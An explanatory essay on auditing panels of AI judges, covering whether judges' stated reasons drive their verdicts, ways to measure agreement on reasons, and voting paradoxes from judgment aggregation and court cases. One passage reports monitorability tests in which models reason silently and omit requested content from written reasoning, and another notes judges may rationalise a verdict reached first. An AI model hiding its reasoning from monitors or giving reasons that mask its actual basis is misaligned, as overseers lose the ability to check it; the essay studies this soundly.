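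The main risk is that a judge accepts any ground that sounds sensible. A developer can check for this with decoys, such as "Accept any answer written in complete sentences". If a judge accepts the decoy, its other yes answers mean little. The order of the grounds may matter too. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the two responses in a comparison, judges kept the same verdict only 64.8% of the time on average, so it is worth shuffling the grounds and asking again. They also found that in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5 to 11 points. Judges may similarly favour grounds written in their own style, so a person or a model from outside the panel should rewrite all the grounds in similar wording.

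Finally, two judges can say yes to the same ground but understand it differently, as Gorsuch and Kagan did with Part II-B. For example, the ground "without quantities" might or might not cover an answer that says "a few capfuls". The developer can give the judges that answer and see whether they apply the ground the same way.

### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

The answers to these four questions show what each judge will endorse. The judge may still have reached its verdict in some other way, then chosen criterion scores and a ground to match it.

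Feuer and colleagues tested one version of this worry on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a public chatbot site. Each judge compared a model's answer with one from a baseline model. It rated the pair on the five criteria, with brief justifications, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers then measured *schematic adherence*, which is how well the judge's own criterion scores predict its overall verdict. They fitted an equation of the form

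$$\text{verdict} = b_0 + b_1(\text{correctness}) + \dots + b_5(\text{style}) + \text{error},$$

and a second one with squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria combined in a more complicated way. If the verdicts follow from the scores by one of these formulas, the error should be small.

| Judge | Variation in verdicts that its scores left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
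| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

For the last of these judges, all five scores together revealed very little about the verdict. These are old models, though, and the figures probably overstate the problem. The equation gives each judge a single set of weights for all 500 questions, but the judges were prompted to consider what mattered for each kind of question. A judge that gave the most weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would look erratic even if it applied its own weights faithfully. Declared trade-offs would help because a researcher could test each verdict against the weights the judge declared for that case.

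High adherence would not settle the matter either, because a judge that picked its favourite first and then marked it up on every criterion would also have almost perfect adherence. The near-identical scores across criteria are what one would expect if judges did that. In a more recent test, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the strict rule and 23 pairs of responses for which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. The model should have declined to name a winner, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid answers. Each time, the verdict followed correctly from its own scores, which showed no conflict. The scores and verdict would look the same whether the model had read the responses differently from the four people or had based its scores on a preference it already had.

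Free-text reasons have this problem too. PRIMEAPE contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with a human preference and a written reason for each criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether a judge's written reason supports its verdict. They used a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another to infer which response each reason favoured. When the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, 65.8% of the reasons still implied the judge's verdict.

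They also showed human readers 390 judges' reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the question or the responses, and asked them to guess the verdict. For wrong verdicts, the readers recovered the judge's choice from 87% of the reasons and the correct choice from only 2%. "Wrong" here means contrary to one annotator's preference, which a second person had reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. Still, an auditor who finds that a judge's reason supports its verdict has learned almost nothing about whether the verdict is right.

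Comparing the judges' reasons with those of human annotators did help to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. By an automatic measure, reasons for correct verdicts covered 36–39% of what the annotators had written, while reasons for wrong verdicts covered 21–23%. So comparing a judge's reason with a trusted person's is more informative than comparing it with the judge's own verdict.

The judges in this experiment wrote each reason before the verdict, but they could have reached the verdict first, because a model can work out a good deal without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests for this ability because developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its written reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues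 (2026) report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than they had expected.

One of the tests used mathematics problems that the models had to solve without any written working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at best. The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

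Solving mathematics problems is different from judging chatbot answers, and a judge that can reason silently may not do so in ordinary use. Still, deciding whether the bleach answer is safe surely takes less work than a 40-minute competition problem, so a strong model could settle on a verdict before it starts writing its reason. Researchers at OpenAI expect this ability to grow. They found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which developers always try to improve.

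### Using a reason that may not be the cause

Courts face the same doubt. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch argued that his colleagues' ordinary reading of the Act was hard to reconcile with their earlier dissents, in which some of them had read broad wording generously enough to let the government require vaccination for 84 million people or cancel $430 billion of student debt. Kagan answered that she had used the same method every time and that the statutes were different. Lower courts do not have to decide who is right. Part II-B has six votes, so they must follow it whatever the justices' reasons for joining it.

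A developer can likewise treat a ground that most of the judges support as a rule the panel has approved. Once the developer adds the rule to the rubric, the judges receive it as an instruction for later cases, so it no longer matters much whether the rule explains their earlier verdicts. The developer still has to test the rule on new outputs, because the judges may approve a rule in the abstract and then reject its results.

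A recorded reason is also a prediction about what would change the verdict. Judge 3 in the bleach example accepts only the ground about quantities, so if an auditor adds quantities to the answer, judge 3 should reject it. If judge 3 still accepts the answer, its verdict had another basis. Judge 1 is harder to test because it accepts all three grounds. Adding quantities should not change its verdict as long as the information is public, so the auditor would learn nothing from a second "accept". The auditor must first write a version to which none of the three grounds applies, check that judge 1 rejects it, and then restore the grounds one at a time. Without the yes-or-no answers, the auditor would not know that judge 1 needs this longer test. The auditor should run each version several times and check that the result holds for other answers before anyone relies on it.

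When a judge gives a fault as its reason, people can often check for the fault directly. If a judge objects that the draft on ibuprofen has no warning about kidney disease, the chatbot's developer can read the draft to see whether the warning is missing. If it is, the objection is useful even if the judge's verdict was actually due to the tone.

A recorded reason is much weaker evidence of what did not affect the verdict than of what did. If a criterion in the rubric turns out to be badly worded, it may have influenced even the judges who did not mention it. The safe course is to correct the wording and run the panel again.

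Agreement on a reason also doesn't replace evidence that the reason is true. If all the judges would approve a model for release because it refuses to help with weapons, the developer knows which claim the approval depends on but still has to test whether the model refuses.

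## Measuring how far agreeing judges differ in their reasons

The yes-or-no answers in the bleach example revealed a ground that all three judges share, but they concern only one output. To find out how often a panel agrees for different reasons, a developer has to compare reasons across hundreds or thousands of outputs, often with only a line of free text from each judge. The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as the same reason.

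### When two reasons count as the same

Judges' answers to individual criteria are the easiest to compare, because they either match or don't. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check reports from three AI research tools against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two judges agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

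This method misses any reason that the rubric leaves out and any difference in how judges understand a question. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, one criterion was whether the chatbot explained its decision. The same judge sometimes took this to mean giving reasoning and sometimes giving supporting evidence.

Reasons written as free text need another method, such as sorting them into categories. Researchers have developed this mainly for *natural language inference*, a task in which people read a text and decide whether a further statement is true, false or possibly either. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts people's explanations for their answers into eight categories, including "absence of mention", for explanations that point out that the text doesn't mention something, and "inferential knowledge", for those that rely on how the world usually works.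 *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied these categories to two more datasets. When a second person sorted 100 explanations from each dataset, the two sorters agreed with a kappa of about 0.8.

One of their examples shows the strength and the weakness of categories. A text says that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing agencies, and people had to judge the statement that the hunches were unrealistic. Three people answered "possibly either" and explained, each in different words, that the text does not say. Their explanations rightly belong together in "absence of mention" despite the different wording. A fourth person also wrote that the text does not call the hunches unrealistic, but concluded that the statement was false. This explanation belongs in the same category but relies on a different rule. The first three think silence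 leaves the question open, while the fourth thinks it means no. They could disagree again about any text that leaves something out.

Assigning each explanation a single category also loses information when someone gives two reasons. Splitting each explanation into separate points first would help. Mikhailov and colleagues describe a system, MetaJudge, that splits human explanations this way and then compares a judge's reasons with the resulting points.

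A third method tests for *entailment*, or whether one statement follows from another. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems that handle both images and text, uses a small language model to test whether response A implies response B and whether B implies A. It links the two responses only if both tests are positive. An alternative that takes less computation turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups texts whose numbers are close. When *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both methods with a person's grouping of the same answers, neither was better on every measure.

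Entailment tests need some changes before they work for grounds. *VISTA*'s prompt tells the model to ignore differences in detail, which makes sense for answers to a question but not for rules. "Accept anything printed on a product's label" and "accept anything public" might look like the same rule at different levels of detail, but only the second covers the toxicology papers. A developer should drop that instruction and record entailment in each direction separately. Accepting anything public implies accepting anything on a label, but not the reverse, so the second rule is broader. *VISTA* also groups two grounds that each match a third, even if they don't match each other, so a chain of small differences can join two quite different grounds.

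The opposite error occurs when people leave out a premise they consider obvious. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tested whether the steps in human-written arguments followed from the premises the writers cited. 230 steps did not, but 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises in the original problem. Likewise, "the label already says this" implies "the information is public" only if one adds that labels are public. A failed test may therefore mean only that a judge did not state a premise.

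All three methods compare what judges wrote, but a developer mostly needs to know whether two grounds would decide later cases the same way. A developer can test this directly by writing a varied set of cases and applying both grounds to each. If both give the same result on fifty such cases, differences in wording hardly matter. Grounds that sound alike are still different if they disagree on the toxicology answer. This test takes more work than the other methods, so it makes sense to use those first and keep the test cases for doubtful matches.

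### How often people agree for different reasons

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 inference problems. Each person explained their own answer, whereas in some earlier datasets people explained an answer someone else had chosen. The researchers treated two explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the text or made different assumptions. In about 13% of the problems, people chose the same answer for very different reasons.

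In one problem, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead. The statement to assess is "I'm so sick of summer". Two people called it false. One assumed that both sentences were about the same season, so winter ruled out summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

Hong and colleagues measured this by category, using four people who had worked on the same problems in each of two datasets, LiveNLI (from Jiang and colleagues) and VariErr (500 problems).

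| How the four people's answers divided | Pairs of explanations in the same category, VariErr | Pairs of explanations in the same category, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three to one | 60% | 56% |
| Two to two | 56% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 54% |

Even when all four people agreed on the answer, between a quarter and two fifths of the pairs of explanations gave different kinds of reasons. In LiveNLI, the reasons were almost as likely to match when the answers were badly split as when they were unanimous. After correction for chance, people who gave the same kind of reason tended to agree on the answer more than people who gave the same answer tended to agree on the kind of reason. A developer who records only the judges' verdicts therefore learns rather little about their reasons.

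Wording would have been a poor measure of how far the reasons differed in VariErr. When all four people agreed on the answer, their explanations shared only about 12% of their two-word sequences, although most were of the same kind.

The 13% figure is consistent with the higher ones in the table because Jiang and colleagues counted problems with very different explanations, while Hong and colleagues counted pairs of explanations in different categories. Anyone who reports how often a panel's reasons differ should say which of these they counted.

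Some of the differences may also come from people's habits of explanation. One person in LiveNLI relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. They might well have accepted each other's reasons, but nobody asked them whether they did.

A person can also keep an answer but change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports on five people who assessed each statement against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, all from problems on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the person kept both the answer and the reason, and in 157 the person kept the answer but gave a new reason. Some change is expected, because a photo contains evidence that its caption leaves out. Still, if a chatbot revises an answer and the judge accepts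 it again, the judge's reason may no longer be the one on record.

### What AI judges see and how they weigh it

AI judges can differ because they see different qualities in the same responses or because they give those qualities different weights. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 AI judges pick the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, each judge also decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. The researchers asked each attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

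For two judges $j$ and $k$, let $y$ be the response that a judge picks as better and $d$ its answer about an attribute. Cao and colleagues define two rates of agreement:

$$A_{\text{same}} = \Pr(d_j = d_k \mid y_j = y_k), \qquad A_{\text{opposite}} = \Pr(d_j = d_k \mid y_j \neq y_k).$$

The researchers measured how often judges agree on an attribute when they pick the same winner and when they pick different winners. A comparison counted only if each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses changed. The researchers excluded two small models that chose the second response about 80% of the time. Among the other 19 judges, attribute agreement averaged 91.9% for the same winner and 85.9% for different winners, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

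So judges who disagree about which response is better still mostly agree about what the responses are like. In one case, eight judges preferred the first of two home workout plans and eleven preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. They apparently differed over which quality mattered more.

Cao and colleagues estimated such weights by fitting an equation that predicts each judge's picks from its attribute answers. Each judge's weights were much the same in either half of the data, but the weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. They still differed when the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute answers with one shared set. With that set, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy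 than to correctness.

This also matters for judges who agree. Suppose one response is more correct, more empathetic and closer to the instructions than the other. Both Gemma models would probably pick it, and they could agree on every attribute, in which case a developer who compared only their criterion answers would find no difference. But the two judges may split if the next pair has a cold response that follows the instructions and a warm one that ignores them. Comparing criterion answers can therefore overstate how far judges agree on a ground, unless the developer also compares the trade-offs they declare.

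The 85.9% figure needs some care because it excludes most comparisons. Only 30% met the conditions for counting when the judges picked the same winner, and 22% when they did not. Using only each judge's first answer and skipping the check on order lowered the two agreement rates to 78.5% and 69.5%. On that basis, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners. When "no clear difference" counted as a separate answer, they agreed about attributes less often than about winners. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that when two judges each consistently see a difference, they usually see the same one.

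The average also hides large differences between attributes. When any of the 21 judges picked different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 66% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64% about which was more factually accurate. So judges often disagree about the facts themselves, and telling them which criterion matters most will not fix that. When Cao and colleagues learned new weights from each dataset's reference labels, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. All 21 judges improved, but more than a quarter of the picks still didn't match the labels.

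### Correcting for chance when one answer dominates

A panel's judges look more consistent than they are if most of the outputs they see are acceptable, as might happen when two judges each assess 100 chatbot answers about household chemicals.

| | Judge 2 accepts | Judge 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 accepts** | 90 | 4 |
| **Judge 1 rejects** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers. But each judge accepts 94% of the time, so even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both accept 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the answers and both reject 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%. That makes 88.7% by chance, before rounding. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

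$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29.$$

If each judge had accepted half of the answers, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Now suppose each judge names its main ground for the 90 answers that both accept.

| | Judge 2: public | Judge 2: warning | Judge 2: no quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1: public** | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| **Judge 1: warning** | 3 | 9 | 6 |
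| **Judge 1: no quantities** | 0 | 3 | 24 |

The two judges name the same ground for 12 + 9 + 24 = 45 answers, or 50%. Judge 1 names the three grounds in 50%, 20% and 30% of cases, and judge 2 in 16.7%, 20% and 63.3%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore (0.5 × 0.167) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.633) = 31.3%, and kappa is 0.27. After correction for chance, the judges agree on reasons almost exactly as much as on verdicts, although the raw rates are 50% and 92%. Both kinds of agreement are only modestly better than chance.

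The most useful number for an auditor is the 27 in the top right corner. It counts the answers for which judge 1 relied on the information being public and judge 2 relied on the lack of quantities. If someone added published quantities to those answers, the judges might well disagree on the verdict. The auditor should first check whether either judge would also accept the other's reason.

The measures from *JudgeProfile* also work here. Suppose both judges also say whether each answer contains quantities. They give the same reply for 88 of the 92 answers on which their verdicts match (96%) and for 6 of the 8 on which their verdicts differ (75%). Eight answers are too few for a reliable percentage, so a developer should report the counts too.

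Kappa becomes unstable when one answer dominates. If the judges had both accepted the two answers they both rejected, they would still agree on 92 out of 100, but kappa would fall from 0.29 to −0.04, which means no agreement beyond chance. The remedy is to add more outputs that the panel is likely to reject, such as the toxicology answer, and then report both raw agreement and kappa.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found this problem in real panels. Its six AI judges each answered the questions below about chatbot responses. Some responses gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, and the others answered requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of judges. The figures below are for responses in English.

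| Question | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it carry warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
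| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed about helpfulness 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. A low alpha doesn't prove that judges apply different standards, because it may only mean that almost every response got the same answer. On the safety of advice, however, the judges' reasons point to a real difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe because it considered any such advice from an AI in a regulated field unsafe, a rule that other judges evidently did not apply.

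When the researchers read the reasons given by another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that it sometimes mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response safe. A program that compared only the answers to the safety question would not detect this, so an auditor should search all of a judge's reasons for a fault before concluding that the judge missed it.

### When judges see the same fault and score it differently

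In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges scored the same 15 exam answers out of 10. Everyone received the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. Three answers reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but did not cite the decisive provision, Section 1023/1, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The examiners gave one of these answers scores of 1, 7 and 8.

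All three examiners agreed that the conclusion was correct and that the citation was missing. The strict examiner thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while the other two thought the candidate had made the point without naming the section. The grading rules allow 0–1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but no rule settles which range applies when a decisive citation is missing.

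The researchers looked most closely at three AI judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. All three named the missing section in their written reasons for each of the three exam answers, and they gave the disputed answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. If reasons were matched by the fault they mention, the examiners and these AI judges would all appear to agree, although their scores range from 1 to 8.

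Two smaller AI judges were just as far apart. GPT-5.4 Nano treated the omission as almost fatal in two of the three exam answers and scored them 1 and 0.5. GPT-5.4 Mini also noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but scored the same two answers 8 and 7.5 because the conclusion was correct.

"The answer omits Section 1023/1" is only an observation. It becomes a ground for the verdict when the judge adds what follows from it, as in "an answer that omits the decisive section scores at most 1". A developer who wants comparable reasons should require both the observation and its consequence, and count two reasons as the same only if both match.

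The three main AI judges agreed with each other more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. Nearly all of that gap came from the three exam answers without the citation. On the other twelve, alpha was 0.79 for the AI judges and 0.73 for the examiners. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 scored the disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently scored them as the strict examiner did. This is a small study of one exam, but *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) also found that three AI judges agreed with each other more than human annotators did about legal reasoning on European human rights cases.

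The examiners' scores show that the grading rules left an important choice open, and that most of the AI judges made it the same way. A developer who saw only the AI judges' scores might therefore conclude that the rules were clear. The rubric's author should make the choice explicitly, and a few people with relevant expertise can help find such gaps by scoring a sample of the same outputs.

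## Choosing between a vote on the verdict and a vote on each reason

When judges vote on each criterion as well as on the verdict, the developer has two sets of votes to count, and the two counts can give opposite results. Suppose that, under the rubric, judges should accept a draft of the chatbot's advice on ibuprofen only if the dose is correct, the necessary warnings are included and the language is plain. Three judges each find just one fault, and each finds a different one.

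| | Correct dose? | Necessary warnings? | Plain language? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |

A *verdict vote* counts only the last column and rejects the draft by three votes to none. A *reason vote* takes the majority answer on each criterion and applies the rubric to those answers. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the reason vote accepts a draft that all three judges rejected. Each judge applied the rubric correctly to its own answers, but each rejection depends on a fault that the other two judges looked for and didn't find.

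This is the doctrinal paradox. It also occurs in reverse, when any one of several grounds is enough for acceptance. The bleach judges seemed to be in this position before anyone asked them about each other's grounds. If each had said yes to its own ground and no to the other two, a vote on the verdict would have accepted the answer three to none, while a vote on each reason would have rejected it, because every ground would have lost two to one.

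### The paradox in court

The law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of how judges decide cases ignored that appellate judges decide in groups. Their standard example, from *The One and the Many* (1993), is a lawsuit over a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, attribute similar, earlier paradoxes to the mathematician Poisson and to a 1921 article by Vacca.

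In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the reverse case determined whether the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. Quimbee's *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* explains that the Court had ruled in 1805 that a citizen of Washington, D.C., is not a citizen of a state. In 1940 Congress passed a law that let D.C. citizens sue in federal court anyway. When a D.C. insurance company used the law to sue a Virginia company in Maryland, the lower courts held that Congress had no power to pass it.

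The justices upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Jackson and two others agreed that D.C. is not a state, but thought Congress could open the courts to D.C. citizens under its separate power to govern the District. Justices Rutledge and Murphy rejected that argument and thought D.C. should count as a state for this purpose. The four dissenters rejected both arguments. A vote on each reason would therefore have struck down the law, because Jackson's argument lost by six votes to three and Rutledge's by seven to two.

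Courts normally count votes on the verdict, but a justice can bring about the result of a vote on each reason by accepting the majority's view on an issue where he disagrees. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) uses *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) as its example of the paradox. The Court had to decide whether a man convicted of murder should have a new trial because prosecutors had used his confession. Five justices thought the confession was coerced, and five thought that using it had not been harmless, but only four thought both. Justice Kennedy, who did not think the confession was coerced, accepted the majority's view on that question and supplied the fifth vote for a new trial.

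AI judges that answer separately can't give way like this, so with a reason vote, the program has to draw the final conclusion. In the ibuprofen example, the program would draw a conclusion that no judge drew, and an auditor who asked why the panel accepted the draft would find no written justification.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't remove the problem

One might suspect that majority voting is to blame and that a cleverer rule would avoid the paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that this is not so. They ask what a good rule for combining judgments should do, and start with three conditions:

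- The rule works for any answers that the judges could give without contradicting themselves (*universal domain*).
- It counts every judge equally (*anonymity*).
- It treats every question alike. If the same judges say yes to two questions, the panel must give both questions the same answer, whatever they are about (*systematicity*).

The panel's answers should also be rational, meaning that they cover every question, don't contradict each other, and include whatever follows from them. The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions if two or more judges must answer two separate questions and also say whether the answer to both is yes.

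Three judges and two criteria are enough for the proof. Judge 1 rates the output as meeting both criteria, judge 2 as meeting only the first, and judge 3 as meeting only the second. Exactly two judges therefore support each of three statements: "it meets the first criterion", "it meets the second criterion" and "it does not meet both". A rule that counts judges equally and treats questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because the panel would then hold that the output fails each criterion and yet meets both. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out a two-thirds vote or any other threshold.

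A developer therefore has to give something up. The reason vote gives up systematicity, because it decides the verdict from the votes on the criteria and ignores the votes on the verdict. In return, the panel's answers are always consistent. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that they are complete only if the answers on the criteria always determine the verdict. A rubric that leaves a trade-off open doesn't meet this condition, so the program would sometimes have results for the criteria but no verdict.

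The verdict vote gives up completeness, because it leaves the panel with no position on any criterion. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that a verdict alone may be enough in law, but not for combining judgments in general. A verdict is also enough for an AI panel that only blocks or shows a single output. A program that counts the votes on the verdict and on each criterion, and reports all the results as the panel's opinion, keeps systematicity, but it will sometimes report that a draft meets every requirement and must be rejected.

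List and Pettit discuss several other ways to avoid contradictory answers. The developer could let one judge decide whenever the votes conflict, which gives up anonymity. Or the panel could take a position only when a very large majority agrees. With $k$ questions, the panel's answers can't contradict each other if each one needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the judges. The ibuprofen rubric has four questions, counting the verdict, so each answer would need more than three quarters of the judges, which means all three in a panel of three. The panel would reject the draft and take no position on the dose, the warnings or the language, which is no better than the verdict vote.

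The most attractive way to avoid inconsistent majority answers depends on the judges rather than the voting rule. Suppose the judges can be put in an order so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Majority voting on every question then gives the same answers as the middle judge, so the majority answers are consistent because that judge's are. The bleach judges can be ordered this way. Judge 1 accepted all three grounds, judge 2 accepted two of them, and judge 3 accepted only one of those two, so the majority answers are judge 2's. The ibuprofen judges can't be ordered this way, because each was strict about something different.

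A developer can also check the rubric for the danger before running the panel. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) proves that majority answers are always consistent if the rules connecting the questions can be written so that each rule links at most two questions. If they can't, some combination of votes will produce an inconsistency. "An answer that reveals a home address is unsafe" links two questions. If most judges say that the answer reveals an address, those judges also say that it is unsafe, so the majorities can't conflict. "Accept if the dose, the warnings and the language all pass" links four questions and can't be broken into smaller rules, so the paradox is possible.

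### Separate votes and unwanted packages

Voting question by question can produce an odd result even when no rule connects the questions. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, cancelled grants that conflicted with the new administration's priorities, following internal guidance on what it would no longer fund. A federal district court struck down both the guidance and the cancellations. The government asked the U.S. Supreme Court for a stay, an order that suspends a ruling while the appeal continues. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the justices divided as follows.

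| Justices | Suspend the ruling on the cancelled grants? | Suspend the ruling on the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Yes | Yes |
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–4 |

Barrett's position became the order, although eight of the nine justices would have treated the two questions alike. Researchers who want their money must now go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government, while challenges to the guidance stay in the ordinary courts. Jackson complained that neither side had suggested this "convoluted procedural outcome".

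The outcome may be unwanted, but it isn't a contradiction. Under the ibuprofen rubric, a draft that meets all three criteria must be accepted, so the majority answers there break the panel's own rule. The justices had no agreed rule that the guidance and the grants must go together. Barrett argued that they were legally distinct, since striking down the guidance does not by itself restore a grant. Chief Justice Roberts and the three who joined him thought they were linked, reasoning that a court that could strike down the guidance could also strike down the cancellations that resulted from it. If a majority had endorsed that link, the order would have contradicted it. Eight justices gave matching answers, but that doesn't mean all eight thought the answers had to match. Kavanaugh also had a separate reason for suspending the ruling on the guidance, which was that the challenge to it would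 probably fail.

The order may even have been the best compromise available. Each group of four probably preferred Barrett's position to the other group's. If so, her position would have beaten either group's by five votes to four.

An AI panel that votes on each edit separately can do much worse. Suppose a developer asks three judges whether a chatbot's answer about cleaning products should keep its quantities and whether it should keep its warning. Judge 1 would keep both. Judge 2 would cut both, because without quantities there is little to warn about. Judge 3 would keep the quantities and cut the warning to save space. The judges vote two to one to keep the quantities and two to one to cut the warning, so the user gets quantities with no warning. Judges 1 and 2 may well consider this the worst of the three versions, in which case it would lose to either of the others by two votes to one.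 When edits affect each other like this, the developer should have the judges compare complete versions in pairs instead of voting on each edit, even though voting on each edit can't produce a contradiction.

### How often each vote is right

Suppose an output must meet two criteria, and whether it meets each one is a matter of fact. Three judges assess it, and each is right about each criterion 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, both between judges and between criteria, though the errors of real AI judges often are not independent. The two votes then perform as follows.

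| Criteria the output really meets | Correct verdict | Reason vote is right | Verdict vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Accept | 61% | 49% |
| One | Reject | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Reject | 95% | 98% |

For the reason vote, start with the chance that a majority is right about one criterion. Either all three judges are right or exactly two are:

$$m = 0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.784.$$

If the output meets both criteria, the reason vote accepts it only when a majority is right about each, which happens $0.784^2 = 61\%$ of the time. If the output meets only one, the reason vote wrongly accepts it when a majority is right about that criterion and wrong about the other. This happens $0.784 \times 0.216 = 17\%$ of the time, so the reason vote is right 83% of the time. If the output meets neither, the reason vote accepts it only when a majority is wrong about each, which happens $0.216^2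 = 5\%$ of the time.

If the output meets both criteria, a judge accepts it only when the judge is right about both, which happens $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the time. If the output meets one criterion, the judge wrongly accepts it $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of the time, so its verdict is right 79% of the time. If the output meets neither, the judge wrongly accepts it $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the time, so its verdict is right 91% of the time. Replacing 0.7 in the formula for $m$ with 0.49, 0.79 and 0.91 gives the verdict vote's chances of being right in the three cases, which are 49%, 89% and 98%.

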